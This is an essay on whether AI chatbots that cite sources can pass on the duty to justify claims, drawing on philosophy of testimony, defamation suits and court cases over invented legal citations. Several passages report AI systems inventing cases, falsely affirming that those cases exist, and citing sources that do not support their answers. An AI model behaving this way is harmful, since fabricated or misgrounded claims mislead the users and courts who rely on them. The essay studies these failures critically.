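When Ben repeats Anna's claim, he takes on a duty, and he passes it to Anna when he sends Carol to her. Suppose Carol instead asks a chatbot, which tells her that the sleeping tablet is unsafe with alcohol and links to the manufacturer's leaflet. The leaflet contains the warning, the chatbot took its answer from the leaflet, and the manufacturer replies to letters. Even so, the chatbot may not have deferred to the manufacturer, because it may never have had a duty that it could pass on.

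1. Only someone who has a duty to justify a claim can pass that duty to someone else.
2. Only someone whom others can hold accountable can have such a duty.
3. Nobody can hold a language model accountable.
4. Therefore, a language model that cites a source passes no duty to anyone.

The first premise is hard to reject. A pharmacy's recorded message might give callers Anna's number for questions about medicines. The recording sends them to the right person, but it has no duty to pass on because it never owed them an explanation. A chatbot's link could be useful in the same way even if the whole argument is sound. Most of the dispute is about whether owing reasons requires accountability, and whether a language model could be accountable.

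### The testimony gap

Most philosophers who have considered the question deny that machines can be morally responsible for what they do. If a driverless car kills someone in a way nobody could have foreseen, there may be no one to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that this also creates a testimony gap. They follow Brandom in treating assertion as an action for which the speaker is responsible. On their view, if machines can't be responsible for their actions, they can't be responsible for assertions either, so they can't testify or even make claims.

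Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines can't be responsible because a responsible being must be able to feel remorse and suffer punishment, and we recognise remorse in people's faces and voices. They ask what it would mean to say that something resembling a filing cabinet felt remorse. They acknowledge that this link between responsibility and the body is controversial, but their main argument depends only on the widely shared conclusion that machines aren't responsible.

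To show what a machine's output lacks, they borrow Brandom's example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, we can infer from its squawk that something red is nearby, as we could from a photocell's signal. A person who says the same words also commits herself to other claims, such as that the thing is coloured and that it is not green. Other people can use what she said as a premise in their reasoning, but with the parrot they can use only the fact that it squawked.

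Unlike a parrot, a language model can usually work out that red things are coloured and aren't green. Sparrow and Flenady reply that ChatGPT can't stop at a red light, and that nobody could hold it responsible if it failed to stop. I don't think the first point helps them, because the software in a driverless car does stop at red lights. Their reply then depends on the second point, which repeats the premise that machines can't be responsible. So the parrot comparison illustrates their conclusion well but gives it little independent support.

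According to Sparrow and Flenady, if machines can't testify, a machine's output is worthless as evidence unless a human vouches for it. We rarely notice this problem because somebody has usually vouched for the machines we rely on. That person doesn't always need to understand how the machine works. It may be enough that they have a record of sound judgment and have watched the machine get things right over time.

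"Worthless" seems too strong. If the parrot squawks only at red things, its squawk is evidence of something red whether or not anyone vouches for the parrot. Someone has to know the parrot's record to use that evidence, and Sparrow and Flenady would say that this person is responsible for relying on it. But an output could lack a speaker to answer for it and still be good evidence.

Vouching doesn't remove the gap entirely. Suppose Ben gets his information about the tablet from a chatbot and repeats it to Carol. When she challenges him, he says, "The chatbot told me." Sparrow and Flenady use the philosopher John McDowell's distinction between justifying a claim and excusing oneself for making it. Ben's reply might excuse him, since it shows he didn't make the claim up. But it doesn't justify the claim, and he remains responsible for it. To justify it, he would have to give reasons for trusting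 the chatbot, perhaps that he had checked its last fifty answers about medicines against the leaflets and found no mistakes.

"Anna told me" is different because Carol can go to Anna, who owes her an answer. It also differs from "the chatbot told me, and here is the leaflet it cited." Sparrow and Flenady's account suggests why citations matter, though they don't discuss them. The manufacturer already vouches for the warning in the leaflet. Nobody has yet vouched for the chatbot's report of the leaflet, but Ben can do so after reading one page, which is much easier than vouching for everything the chatbot might say about medicines.

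Sparrow and Flenady also warn against making people answer for outputs they had no way to check. They think communities have to work out who may vouch for a machine, much as judges develop the common law case by case, and that a community can always find later that it was wrong to trust a machine. They therefore say we can plaster over the testimony gap but never close it.

### Holding the chatbot responsible

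Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, agrees that speech creates duties, but he thinks the chatbot is the best candidate to bear them. He emphasises that these duties are owed to particular people. Someone who tells a friend that the bank opens on Sundays owes that friend, not the public at large, a good reason for saying so.

Löhr imagines Alexa 2.0, a household assistant that takes about a year to learn its owner's habits. It says that a film starts at 8 pm, which was correct for Hong Kong, but the owner is back in Amsterdam. The owner complains, and Alexa apologises and promises to be more careful. Löhr argues that our only words for this exchange are "statement", "apology" and "promise", which all normally imply that somebody has taken on a commitment.

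Amazon is the obvious candidate to answer for what Alexa says. If the owner orders chocolate through Alexa and receives socks, Löhr accepts that Amazon owes the apology. But if Alexa wrongly says that the sun is shining, he thinks a complaint to Amazon would be misplaced, because the company sold a device that has to learn from its mistakes, warned the buyer about this, and couldn't have predicted the error. If the errors continue after Alexa should have learned, Amazon has sold a defective product and so broken a promise about it, which isn't the same as making a false statement about the weather.

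Löhr concludes that we can either broaden our concept of responsibility to include some chatbots or say that they never state or promise anything, which would leave us unable to describe what they do. He prefers to broaden the concept.

Löhr's argument shows at most that Amazon isn't responsible for every sentence. It doesn't follow that Alexa is, because there may be nobody responsible at all, and Löhr himself says that chatbots don't seem capable of responsibility. His example also depends on a device that changes after the company has sold it, and many chatbots change much less. Reynolds (2026) points out in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that when a user corrects a chatbot that keeps no record of past conversations, the correction lasts only for that conversation and the model's weights stay the same. If the model keeps giving everyone the same wrong answer, its maker can't easily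 blame the way a particular owner has trained it.

Brandom's account of responsibility might offer Löhr some help. On this account, people have responsibilities because others hold them responsible, and the recognition must be mutual. In an example that Sparrow and Flenady repeat, I count as a good chess player only if players whose judgment I recognise also recognise me as one. So perhaps we could give a chatbot responsibilities by treating it as if it had some, but only if it accepted our right to criticise it. Chatbots produce words of acceptance when users correct them, but philosophers disagree about whether that is enough.

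According to Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, Butlin and Viebahn think that current chatbots can't make assertions. They argue that a speaker can assert only if other people can sanction it for bad assertions. This requires that people keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of how often a chatbot is right, and training on human feedback may make some chatbots sensitive to their users' judgments. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for current chatbots, because these systems don't seem to have interests.

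They compare a chatbot with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to criticism, but we wouldn't say that it had made assertions or that anyone had punished it. Ben, by contrast, doesn't want Carol to stop believing him, so she has some assurance that he will take care when he names a source.

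### Speaking for a company

One could also reject the argument's conclusion by saying that the chatbot speaks for someone who can be responsible, as Philip Nickel proposed in 2013. He imagined a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but Nickel thinks the request is her father's, and so is the responsibility for it. Similarly, a chatbot could make assertions as a proxy for the company that runs it. The company would then owe users reasons for them, and could defer to a leaflet by having the chatbot link to it.

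The first of Williams and Bayne's two objections is that we can't easily say who is speaking when a general-purpose chatbot answers, whereas we know whose request the daughter is making. Nobody at the company has seen the answer about the tablet, and the company may have no view about tablets. The proposal works better for Green and Michel's example of a police department that uses a language system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses every fine the system issues. It would also work for a chatbot that the manufacturer put on its own website and promised to stand behind. Williams and Bayne reply that these cases leave out the ordinary chatbots that made the question interesting.

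Their other objection, which comes from Butlin and Viebahn, is that people can be proxies in two ways. When someone reads out another person's script, only the writer makes an assertion. A spokesperson decides what to say on another person's behalf, and in doing so makes their own claims about what that person thinks. A chatbot clearly does more than read out a script. But if it is like a spokesperson, it needs the same abilities as any other speaker, including whatever makes a speaker accountable, which is the requirement the proposal was supposed to avoid.

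I find the first objection more convincing. A company can answer for a sentence that none of its employees has read, as a newspaper does when it prints a reader's letter. But the company has to accept that responsibility or be given it, and building the chatbot doesn't seem to be enough.

Williams and Bayne also reject Fintan Mallory's suggestion that users only make believe that a chatbot is talking to them, as children might pretend that a cardboard box is a fire engine. They think this ignores real differences between a chatbot and a calculator. They consider chatbots "proto-asserters", like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She doesn't fully understand what she is doing, but she is on the way to making assertions. Chatbots also have some of the features of speakers, since they often defend and explain their claims, and withdraw them when users show that they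 are wrong.

If accountability comes in degrees, perhaps deferral does too. When a toddler says "Daddy says no wine with the tablet", Carol learns that the father is the right person to ask, and she would ask him. But she wouldn't think the toddler had owed her a reason until then. Even if Williams and Bayne are right about assertion, having something to lose is what matters most for passing on a burden, and it is what chatbots most clearly lack.

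### Whether searching makes a chatbot an authority

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus asks whether readers have any good reason to believe what a chatbot tells them. He considers five things people usually check when judging an unfamiliar source: whether it is an established authority, whether it sounds like an expert, whether what it says is plausible, whether it is right about things they already know, and whether other sources agree with it. He argues that none of these checks works properly with chatbots, although readers can still reject obviously absurd claims.

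Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be an authority because it can't care about the truth. It represents what people say but has no independent connection to the things they talk about. A language model trained on records of chess games, along with commentary and gossip about chess, might play fairly well, then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer. In 2023 Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science. It replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, though the name itself rules out Popper and Lewis.

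These examples come from a model with no access to documents. Magnus says that citing properly means consulting sources and searching library records. Chatbots that search the web now do roughly that, so this part of his case no longer applies to them in the same way. His case was probably too strong here even for models without search, since the best recent ones almost never made up a section of Thai law when answering from memory.

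Reynolds explains more precisely what searching adds. A model without search can reflect only corrections that people made before its training ended. With a search tool, a change to the manufacturer's leaflet yesterday can affect today's answer. Reynolds therefore assesses the whole arrangement, including the search tool and anyone who checks the result, rather than just the model. Searching can also be "decorative", when a system searches but the documents don't constrain its answer. It may find an old copy of the leaflet, half a warning, or a page that only uses similar words. One example is the model that confirmed PayPal's former chief executive without opening any of its search results.

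To correct mistakes, an arrangement also has to detect and act on them. Reynolds describes a monitor that detects when a thermometer's readings start to drift. If the people in charge ignore every alert, the readings stay wrong. Similarly, a chatbot might retrieve the new leaflet and still repeat the old warning.

Retrieval partly restores the methods that Magnus found inadequate. Carol can ask whether the manufacturer is an authority, though she can't sensibly ask this about the chatbot. She can also compare several sources, provided she remembers that one system chose them all. But the chatbot's prose sounds equally expert whether or not the page supports it.

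His deeper claim, that a chatbot has no grasp of anything except language, is less certain. Williams and Bayne describe experiments in which researchers found patterns inside models that tracked whether statements were true. When the researchers altered those patterns, the models treated false statements as true. But we can answer the question about standing without settling this. A chatbot that searches could be an excellent guide to authorities without being an authority itself, just as a barometer can track the weather very well without owing anyone a reason for its forecast.

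### The model as an index

A library catalogue is also a guide to authorities, and nobody worries that it can't be held responsible. Perhaps we should think of a chatbot that cites sources as being like a catalogue. On this view, Carol follows the link and relies on the leaflet herself, so the chatbot doesn't defer to the manufacturer and doesn't need to. If she then tells her sister about the danger, she makes an assertion of her own and can defer to the manufacturer like anyone else.

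Edward Craig distinguished informants, who tell us things, from indicators, which we learn from by observing them. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) suggests that language models might be indicators, like reliable clocks. Almotahari argues that people who share knowledge in conversation show each other a kind of respect by taking proper account of what the other person wants to find out, and that anyone who shows this respect is owed it in return. Since we don't owe it to present-day models, Almotahari concludes that they can't be showing it to us, and so can't make assertions in the way people do.

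People don't treat chatbots much like clocks or catalogues, though. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, points out that people argue with chatbots, accept their corrections, and get frustrated when they are evasive. Petruzella's main concern is what AI systems say about their own inner states, but the observation applies to any subject. It shows that the index view doesn't describe how most people use chatbots, but it doesn't show that chatbots owe their users reasons, since drivers also argue with satnavs, which have no resulting duty to explain the route.

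The index view is most plausible when a chatbot shows only an extract. Suppose Carol asks about the tablet and sees the sentence "Do not drink alcohol while taking this medicine", with a link to the leaflet. The words are the manufacturer's. If ordinary software copied them, as in Anthropic's citation feature, Carol doesn't rely on the model to quote correctly. She still relies on it to choose the right sentence, which a catalogue doesn't do. The next line might say that the warning continues for a day after the last dose, and she wouldn't know unless she opened the leaflet.

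When the chatbot paraphrases the leaflet, what Carol relies on depends on whether she opens the link. If it writes "the tablet is unsafe with alcohol" and she then reads the leaflet, the sentence has pointed her to the source, like a catalogue entry, and she can forget its wording. But people rarely open the links. If Carol doesn't, she has only the chatbot's sentence, so she can't be relying on the leaflet's words. At best she is using the chatbot as an indicator, and if her sister asks why she trusts it, she has to defend its record herself. That could be difficult, since chatbots often cite pages that don't support what they write.

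The view fails when a chatbot combines sources that disagree. Suppose the leaflet forbids alcohol. A hospital's website says a small glass at lunch is unlikely to matter if the patient takes the tablet at bedtime. A review article says there have been too few trials to know. The chatbot writes, "Light drinking earlier in the day is probably safe for most healthy adults", and links to all three.

Carol opens every link and doesn't find the chatbot's claim anywhere. The manufacturer disagrees with it, the hospital said something narrower, and the reviewers declined to give an answer. The claim depends on a judgment about how much weight each source deserves that appears in none of the sources, so the citations don't support it. If Anna had written the sentence, Carol could ask her why she trusted the hospital more than the manufacturer.

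The essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* objects to AI-written text partly because readers can't trace its claims to the people who first made them. If two people accuse a third of lying, it matters whether they both heard it from the same person. Links answer this objection when the chatbot quotes an extract, or when it paraphrases accurately and readers follow the links. They don't answer it for the chatbot's conclusion about light drinking, although the three links there make that sentence look better sourced than the others.

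The chatbot could have remained an index by reporting that the manufacturer forbids alcohol, the hospital allows a small glass at lunch, and the review found too little evidence, with a separate link for each. Carol would then have had to weigh the sources herself, which is less convenient, but she would have known whom to ask about each claim.

### Notices that tell users to check

The companies that run chatbots could take responsibility for the judgments their systems make, but in their notices they mostly tell users to do the checking. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) collects several examples. Google warned that Gemini might give inaccurate information, "so double-check its responses". Microsoft told Bing users to use their own judgment and check the facts before making decisions, yet also advertised Bing as a way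 to "get an actual answer". OpenAI currently gives similar advice, telling users to open the cited source.

A general notice is a weaker hedge than Anna's statement that she only thinks the tablet is unsafe. The notice applies equally to the boiling point of water and to the chatbot's guess about light drinking, so Carol can't use it to work out which answers to doubt. Wachter and colleagues add that such notices are easy to miss, and that the answers themselves rarely express uncertainty.

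If the notice does succeed, the company has declined to vouch for the answer. On Sparrow and Flenady's account, someone else must then vouch for it, and that is usually left to the user. This may be reasonable when the answer links to a short leaflet, but it is less so when checking would mean reading three documents and deciding between them, because many people ask a chatbot to avoid doing that. Google once offered a button that searched for web pages to compare with Gemini's answers, but warned that this feature could make mistakes too and that the pages it found might contradict the answer they seemed to match.

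### Defamation by search answers

Google has defended something like the index view in court. In 2026 two publishers in Munich complained about the results of searches for their names with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, according to UTS (2026). The AI Overview linked the publishers to fraud. PPC Land reports that it included sections on the characteristics of the alleged scheme and what readers could do about it. After the publishers sent Google a legal warning, a search in February still produced a similar answer.

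Search engines usually have some protection against such complaints because they send users to content they don't control, as ASIS International explains. Google argued that the overview's content wasn't its own, but the Munich Regional Court disagreed. It found that the overview combined material from several sources, arranged it in a way that none of them had, and gave an independent answer. It also rejected the argument that users could check the answer by following the links, according to Cottrill Research's *German Court Nails It* (2026).

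The court drew its line at about the point where the index view fails, which is where a system goes beyond linking to other people's claims and synthesizes a new one. Google might have found it easier to defend an overview made up entirely of quotations, although in countries with a repetition rule, quoting a false accusation can be enough for liability.

The ruling is preliminary and took the form of a temporary injunction. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* (2026) describes it as apparently the first to hold Google directly responsible for false claims in an AI Overview. Google called the errors narrow and said it would appeal. The ruling has a rough precedent in an earlier decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which found Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. Wachter and colleagues had identified that earlier case as the most promising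 route to a legal duty of truthfulness for the companies behind language models.

In the United States, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in March 2025. PPC Land reports that customers had been cancelling their contracts, and that some said they had read on Google that its state's attorney general had sued the company. The attorney general had sued other solar businesses, but never Wolf River. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* quotes the company's allegation that Google's overview cited numerous sources, none of which contained the claim. If that is right, anyone who read the cited pages would have found that they didn't support the claim, but the customers who cancelled evidently hadn't read them.

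The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over chatbot answers that falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes, and he alleges that the chatbots also invented the sources they gave for these claims. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Google had assumed for its motion that a chatbot's answer can be defamatory, and the judge took no position on that question. Google has also pointed to a disclaimer about the accuracy of its answers.

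In the same case, Starbuck oddly treats a chatbot as an informant. He says Google's AI told him it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a deliberate bias against people like him. Google objects that the AI's "admission" is unreliable. The judge was unwilling to reject the theory of bias before the parties had exchanged evidence. She said it was too early to rule out that the system could understand its own programming, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports.

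Even if all these plaintiffs won, Carol would still have nobody to ask about the tablet. Defamation law makes a company answer to the people whose reputations it has damaged, but whoever makes a claim owes reasons to the person who heard it, as Löhr's example of the bank shows. A court could order Google to pay Wolf River without giving readers the right to ask Google for its reasons.

A company could accept that duty voluntarily. It might employ people to look into answers that users challenge, then defend each answer or send a correction to everyone who received it. The chatbot's sentences would then work much more like the company's own assertions, and the company could use the chatbot's links to pass challenges on to the sources. This would be expensive for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but it could start with answers about medicines, where the official leaflets are easy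 to find.

Without such an arrangement, Carol takes on the burden of proof as soon as she repeats an answer. She can refer her sister to the manufacturer if she has read the leaflet, but if she repeats the chatbot's conclusion about light drinking, she has to explain why the hospital's advice should count for more than the manufacturer's. A lawyer who signs a brief written with a chatbot likewise has to answer a judge's questions about it.

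## Invented cases in court filings

Court filings are a good test of whether naming a source passes on the burden of proof, because a court may have to follow a cited case. The manufacturer's leaflet gives Carol a reason to believe that the sleeping tablet is unsafe with alcohol, but the tablet would be just as unsafe without the leaflet. In countries that follow precedent, such as England and the United States, an earlier decision is itself part of the law. A lower court generally has to follow a higher court's ruling on the same question, even if the judge thinks the ruling was a mistake. The lawyer who cites the ruling doesn't have to show that it was right, although the other side can reply that the facts were different or that a later court overruled it.

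Few chatbot users open the links to cited sources, but opposing lawyers are paid to look for weak points in a filing, and looking up the cited cases is an easy way to find them. Paseri and Durante (2025), in *Examining epistemological challenges of large language models in law*, observe that every legal claim is open to scrutiny by a counterparty and a third party, which in a lawsuit means the opponent and the judge. A challenge in court also reaches a named person, who signed the filing, so we can ask who owes reasons for its claims without first settling whether a chatbot can owe them.

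### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. In March 2023 Mata's lawyers replied that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and cited several decisions that seemed to support this.

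Judge Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) describes how two lawyers came to cite invented cases. Steven Schwartz researched and wrote the filing, but his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it because Schwartz wasn't admitted to practice in that court. Their firm's research service gave Schwartz little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". He asked it to argue that bankruptcy paused the time limit for suing, then to provide case law, and then to show him more cases, and ChatGPT made up cases in response.

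This version of ChatGPT had no retrieval, so it generated the names, judges and docket numbers from parametric memory. Schwartz saw only summaries and excerpts of the cases. When Avianca's lawyers wrote that they couldn't find most of them, he told himself that "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere", perhaps in an unpublished decision.

The most prominent invented case was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, presented as a 2019 ruling by three real federal appeals judges. It starts as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese but turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese, who couldn't board an overbooked flight. It cites nonexistent decisions and irrelevant real ones. Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent.

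Schwartz looked for *Varghese* and couldn't find it. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and the reply was that it "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases. Schwartz first presented this exchange to the court as a sign that ChatGPT had misled him, but later said it had confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT's answers were unreliable. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith.

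Whenever Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, its answer was no help, because someone who doubts that a source exists learns nothing from hearing whoever cited it repeat that it does. Schwartz knew of free websites where anyone could enter a citation and read the decision, and his own failed search was better evidence than anything ChatGPT could tell him.

Judge Castel ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, and they filed the excerpts that ChatGPT had written. He then imposed a $5,000 penalty jointly on Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge whom the fake opinions named as an author. The lawyers never withdrew the filing, and Castel said the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca questioned the cases.

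### Counting the cases since

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of similar cases. It listed 206 in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 1,352 by April 2026, according to Charlotin's own page. Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, reports that the total had reached 2,184 on October 10, 2026, with 1,492 of them in the United States. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gives a total of 2,203, apparently from the same database a little later, of which 1,264 date from 2026.

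Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on content invented by AI. Most involve fake citations, but some involve other AI-generated arguments. An opponent's accusation isn't normally enough for a case to be included, though Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was used.

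The total therefore leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed, and any that a lawyer withdrew before a judge commented on them. Charlotin told NPR that he suspected there were many more. Nobody knows how many filings are written with AI, so the total can't be used to work out how common the problem is among them. Some of the growth may come from judges and opponents checking more carefully.

Demir counts 933 matters, about 42 percent of the total, in which someone cited a real authority for something it doesn't support.

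### What retrieval changes

Legal publishers now sell something like the search engine that Schwartz imagined. Their chatbots search databases of real decisions before they answer, which should prevent inventions like *Varghese*. LexisNexis advertised that its product, Lexis+ AI, delivered "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested such claims with 202 questions that the researchers had registered publicly in advance. About 40 percent were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. The rest covered recent changes in the law, differences between jurisdictions, or simple facts about a case, or contained a false premise. The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and GPT-4 without a search tool, and scored every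 answer by hand.

Magesh and colleagues called an answer correct if it was relevant and accurate about the law. A correct answer could still be misgrounded if it cited a source that didn't support it. In their example, a chatbot correctly says that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, the decision that requires police to warn suspects of their rights. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was either false or misgrounded.

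Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on a little over a sixth of the questions, and Westlaw's tool on a third. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's tool about 42 percent. Ask Practical Law AI answered only about 20 percent accurately, because it refused to answer, or cited nothing for its main claims, more than 60 percent of the time.

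These rates combine false statements with true statements that have the wrong source, so they aren't comparable with the rates of unsupported citations in the earlier audits. But the published examples show that a system with real cases to work with tends to misreport what they say. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the Court had held. In another answer, it said that a court had recognised players' rights in things they made in the online game Second Life, when the court had only described an announcement by the company that ran the game.

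Lexis+ AI cited *Byrd v. State* for a Missouri law that made it a crime to sleep on state-owned land without permission. The opinion describes that law, but the court struck it down. Someone who compared the chatbot's answer with only the paragraph describing the law might conclude that the citation was fine. A judicial opinion includes the parties' arguments and lower courts' rulings along with the court's own decision, and a later court may have overruled it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should ask whether a source has authority for the claim in the relevant place, at the relevant date and at that stage of the case.

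Magesh and colleagues also noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled decision without citing it. They suspect that the tool adds citations after writing a statement and suppresses those to cases Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, the tool keeps the mistake but removes the citation that would have warned the lawyer.

The researchers ran the test between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its product soon afterward. The study appeared in a journal in 2025, and people still cite its error rates as if they were current. For instance, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* says in 2026 that legal research systems with retrieval "do" hallucinate at rates of 17 to 33 percent.

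No one seems to have repeated the test on the current products, but some later studies partly overlap with it. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians graded answers to about 200 American legal research questions without knowing who or what had written them. Three specialised legal products scored 78 to 81 percent for accuracy, and ChatGPT with web search scored 80 percent. The four products' overall scores, which also reflected the quality of the sources and the presentation, ranged from 74 to 78 percent, compared with 69 percent for lawyers who worked without generative AI. The specialised products scored six points higher than ChatGPT for their sources.

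That is much better than the 2024 result, but neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis took part. Vals AI tests only companies that agree to it and lets them withdraw before publication, and at least one participant is its customer. The lawyers may also have lost points for giving shorter answers.

The Westlaw and LexisNexis tools did badly in *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in different states. Westlaw's tool for comparing states answered 58 percent correctly and Lexis+ AI 64 percent, while answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50 percent. Westlaw's tool answered, for example, that Alaska could deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, and cited unrelated sections of the law.

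Those scores may be too low. The answer key came from government lawyers who had missed some laws, and Afane and colleagues corrected for this only when scoring a research tool that some of them had helped develop. The correction raised that tool's accuracy from 83 to 92 percent. Westlaw also limited each question to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the background.

A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described a similar problem, saying that the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools often cite cases that don't support what the answer says. In the defender's example, a tool asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity might answer that one court does under certain conditions, and cite a decision that says something else.

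One reason may be that models tend to name a wrong authority rather than none. Demir gave models passages from court opinions, each with the description of a cited case removed, and asked them to choose the missing description from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the right description with a wrong one, so the correct answer was "none". Six generative models still picked a description in 38 to 86 percent of those questions. Most were small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so leading models may do better.

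Lawyers often unknowingly ask models for cases that may not exist. Schwartz asked ChatGPT for decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, and there may not have been any. A tool with a good database might have reported that there were none. It might also have returned the closest real case, which Avianca's lawyers would have taken longer to rule out than an invented one.

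### What a signature commits a lawyer to

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs or files a document in an American federal court certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, or in a reasonable argument for changing the law. They certify this to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule also covers people who represent themselves.

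An incorrect statement of law doesn't by itself violate Rule 11, according to an appeals court ruling that Castel cites. A lawyer who reads a real case carefully and draws the wrong conclusion from it has usually complied. But a fake opinion isn't existing law, and a lawyer who cites one without looking for it in a law library or database hasn't made a reasonable inquiry.

In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court treated the signer's duty as personal. A lawyer had signed papers on behalf of his firm, and a lower court had penalised them both. The Supreme Court held that the rule, as it then stood, allowed a penalty only against the individual who signed, since its purpose was to make that person take responsibility for the papers' contents. A 1993 amendment made firms jointly responsible in all but exceptional circumstances, but the signer still could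 not pass the duty on to the firm.

English law reaches much the same position through lawyers' professional duties. In *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025), the High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' collection of judgments, before relying on them. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research.

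In the first case, a trainee barrister named Sarah Forey argued that Haringey council had to house a homeless man while it reviewed his case. She cited five decisions that didn't exist. One had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. Forey denied using AI tools for her research, though she later said she might have read AI summaries in search results without realising. The court thought she had either invented the citations deliberately or used AI and lied about it.

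She also argued that the legal principles were sound and that other cases supported them. In court, someone compared her citations to a tin with the wrong label but the right product inside. The judges replied that this "entirely misses the point". Until a lawyer names the supporting cases, a judge can't read them to see what they require, and the other side can't argue that they don't apply.

Forey also misstated the law. She wrote that it required the council to provide housing during a review, but the statute uses the word "may". She later identified a real case that she said she had meant to cite, but it concerned a different part of the statute.

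The other case was a claim for £89.4 million against a Qatari bank. The client, Hamad Al-Haroun, had used AI and other online tools to do legal research, and his solicitor had put the results before the court without checking them. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that didn't exist, and the filings misstated the contents of many of the others. One of the fake decisions was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge reading the papers.

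### Relying on a colleague

LoDuca, who signed the filing in *Mata*, hadn't used ChatGPT and didn't know that Schwartz had. He checked the document for style and trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, to have done the research properly. Ben relies on Anna in roughly the same way, and in most conversations that would be enough.

Castel compared LoDuca with a lawyer in an earlier case, *Braun v. Zhiguo Fu*, who had signed a complaint that wrongly described the client as a shareholder. That lawyer had relied on the client's sworn statement, senior colleagues' statements and documents in the firm's files, and had no reason to suspect any of them. The court imposed no penalty. LoDuca, by contrast, hadn't read any of the cited cases or asked Schwartz anything about them, and he knew that Schwartz had little experience of federal law.

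They also differ in how easily the lawyer can check the claim, which Castel doesn't discuss. A lawyer may have no way to check independently what shares a client owns, so it makes sense to rely on other people for that. But anyone with a library card or an internet connection can usually find out whether a published decision exists. Taking a colleague's word for something is less reasonable when it is easier to check.

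The judges in *Ayinde* also distinguished between people who had relied on Forey. A paralegal had forwarded the council's letters, asked Forey for copies of the cases, and done what her supervisor told her. The court found that she wasn't at fault in any way. Her supervisor, a solicitor, hadn't suspected that a barrister would cite cases that didn't exist. But the council had told him plainly that it couldn't find them, and he had then approved Forey's draft reply, which dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". The court referred him to his regulator.

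Castel expected LoDuca to check before anyone had raised a doubt, and treated his signing without any inquiry as bad faith. The High Court judged the solicitor mainly by what he did after the council's warning. However, an earlier judge had ordered his law centre and Forey to pay the council £2,000 each.

A ruling from November 2026 separates responsibility from punishment more clearly. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third was local counsel, a lawyer who helps colleagues from elsewhere appear in a local court. He said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, and the judge apparently accepted this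 as a reason not to fine him.

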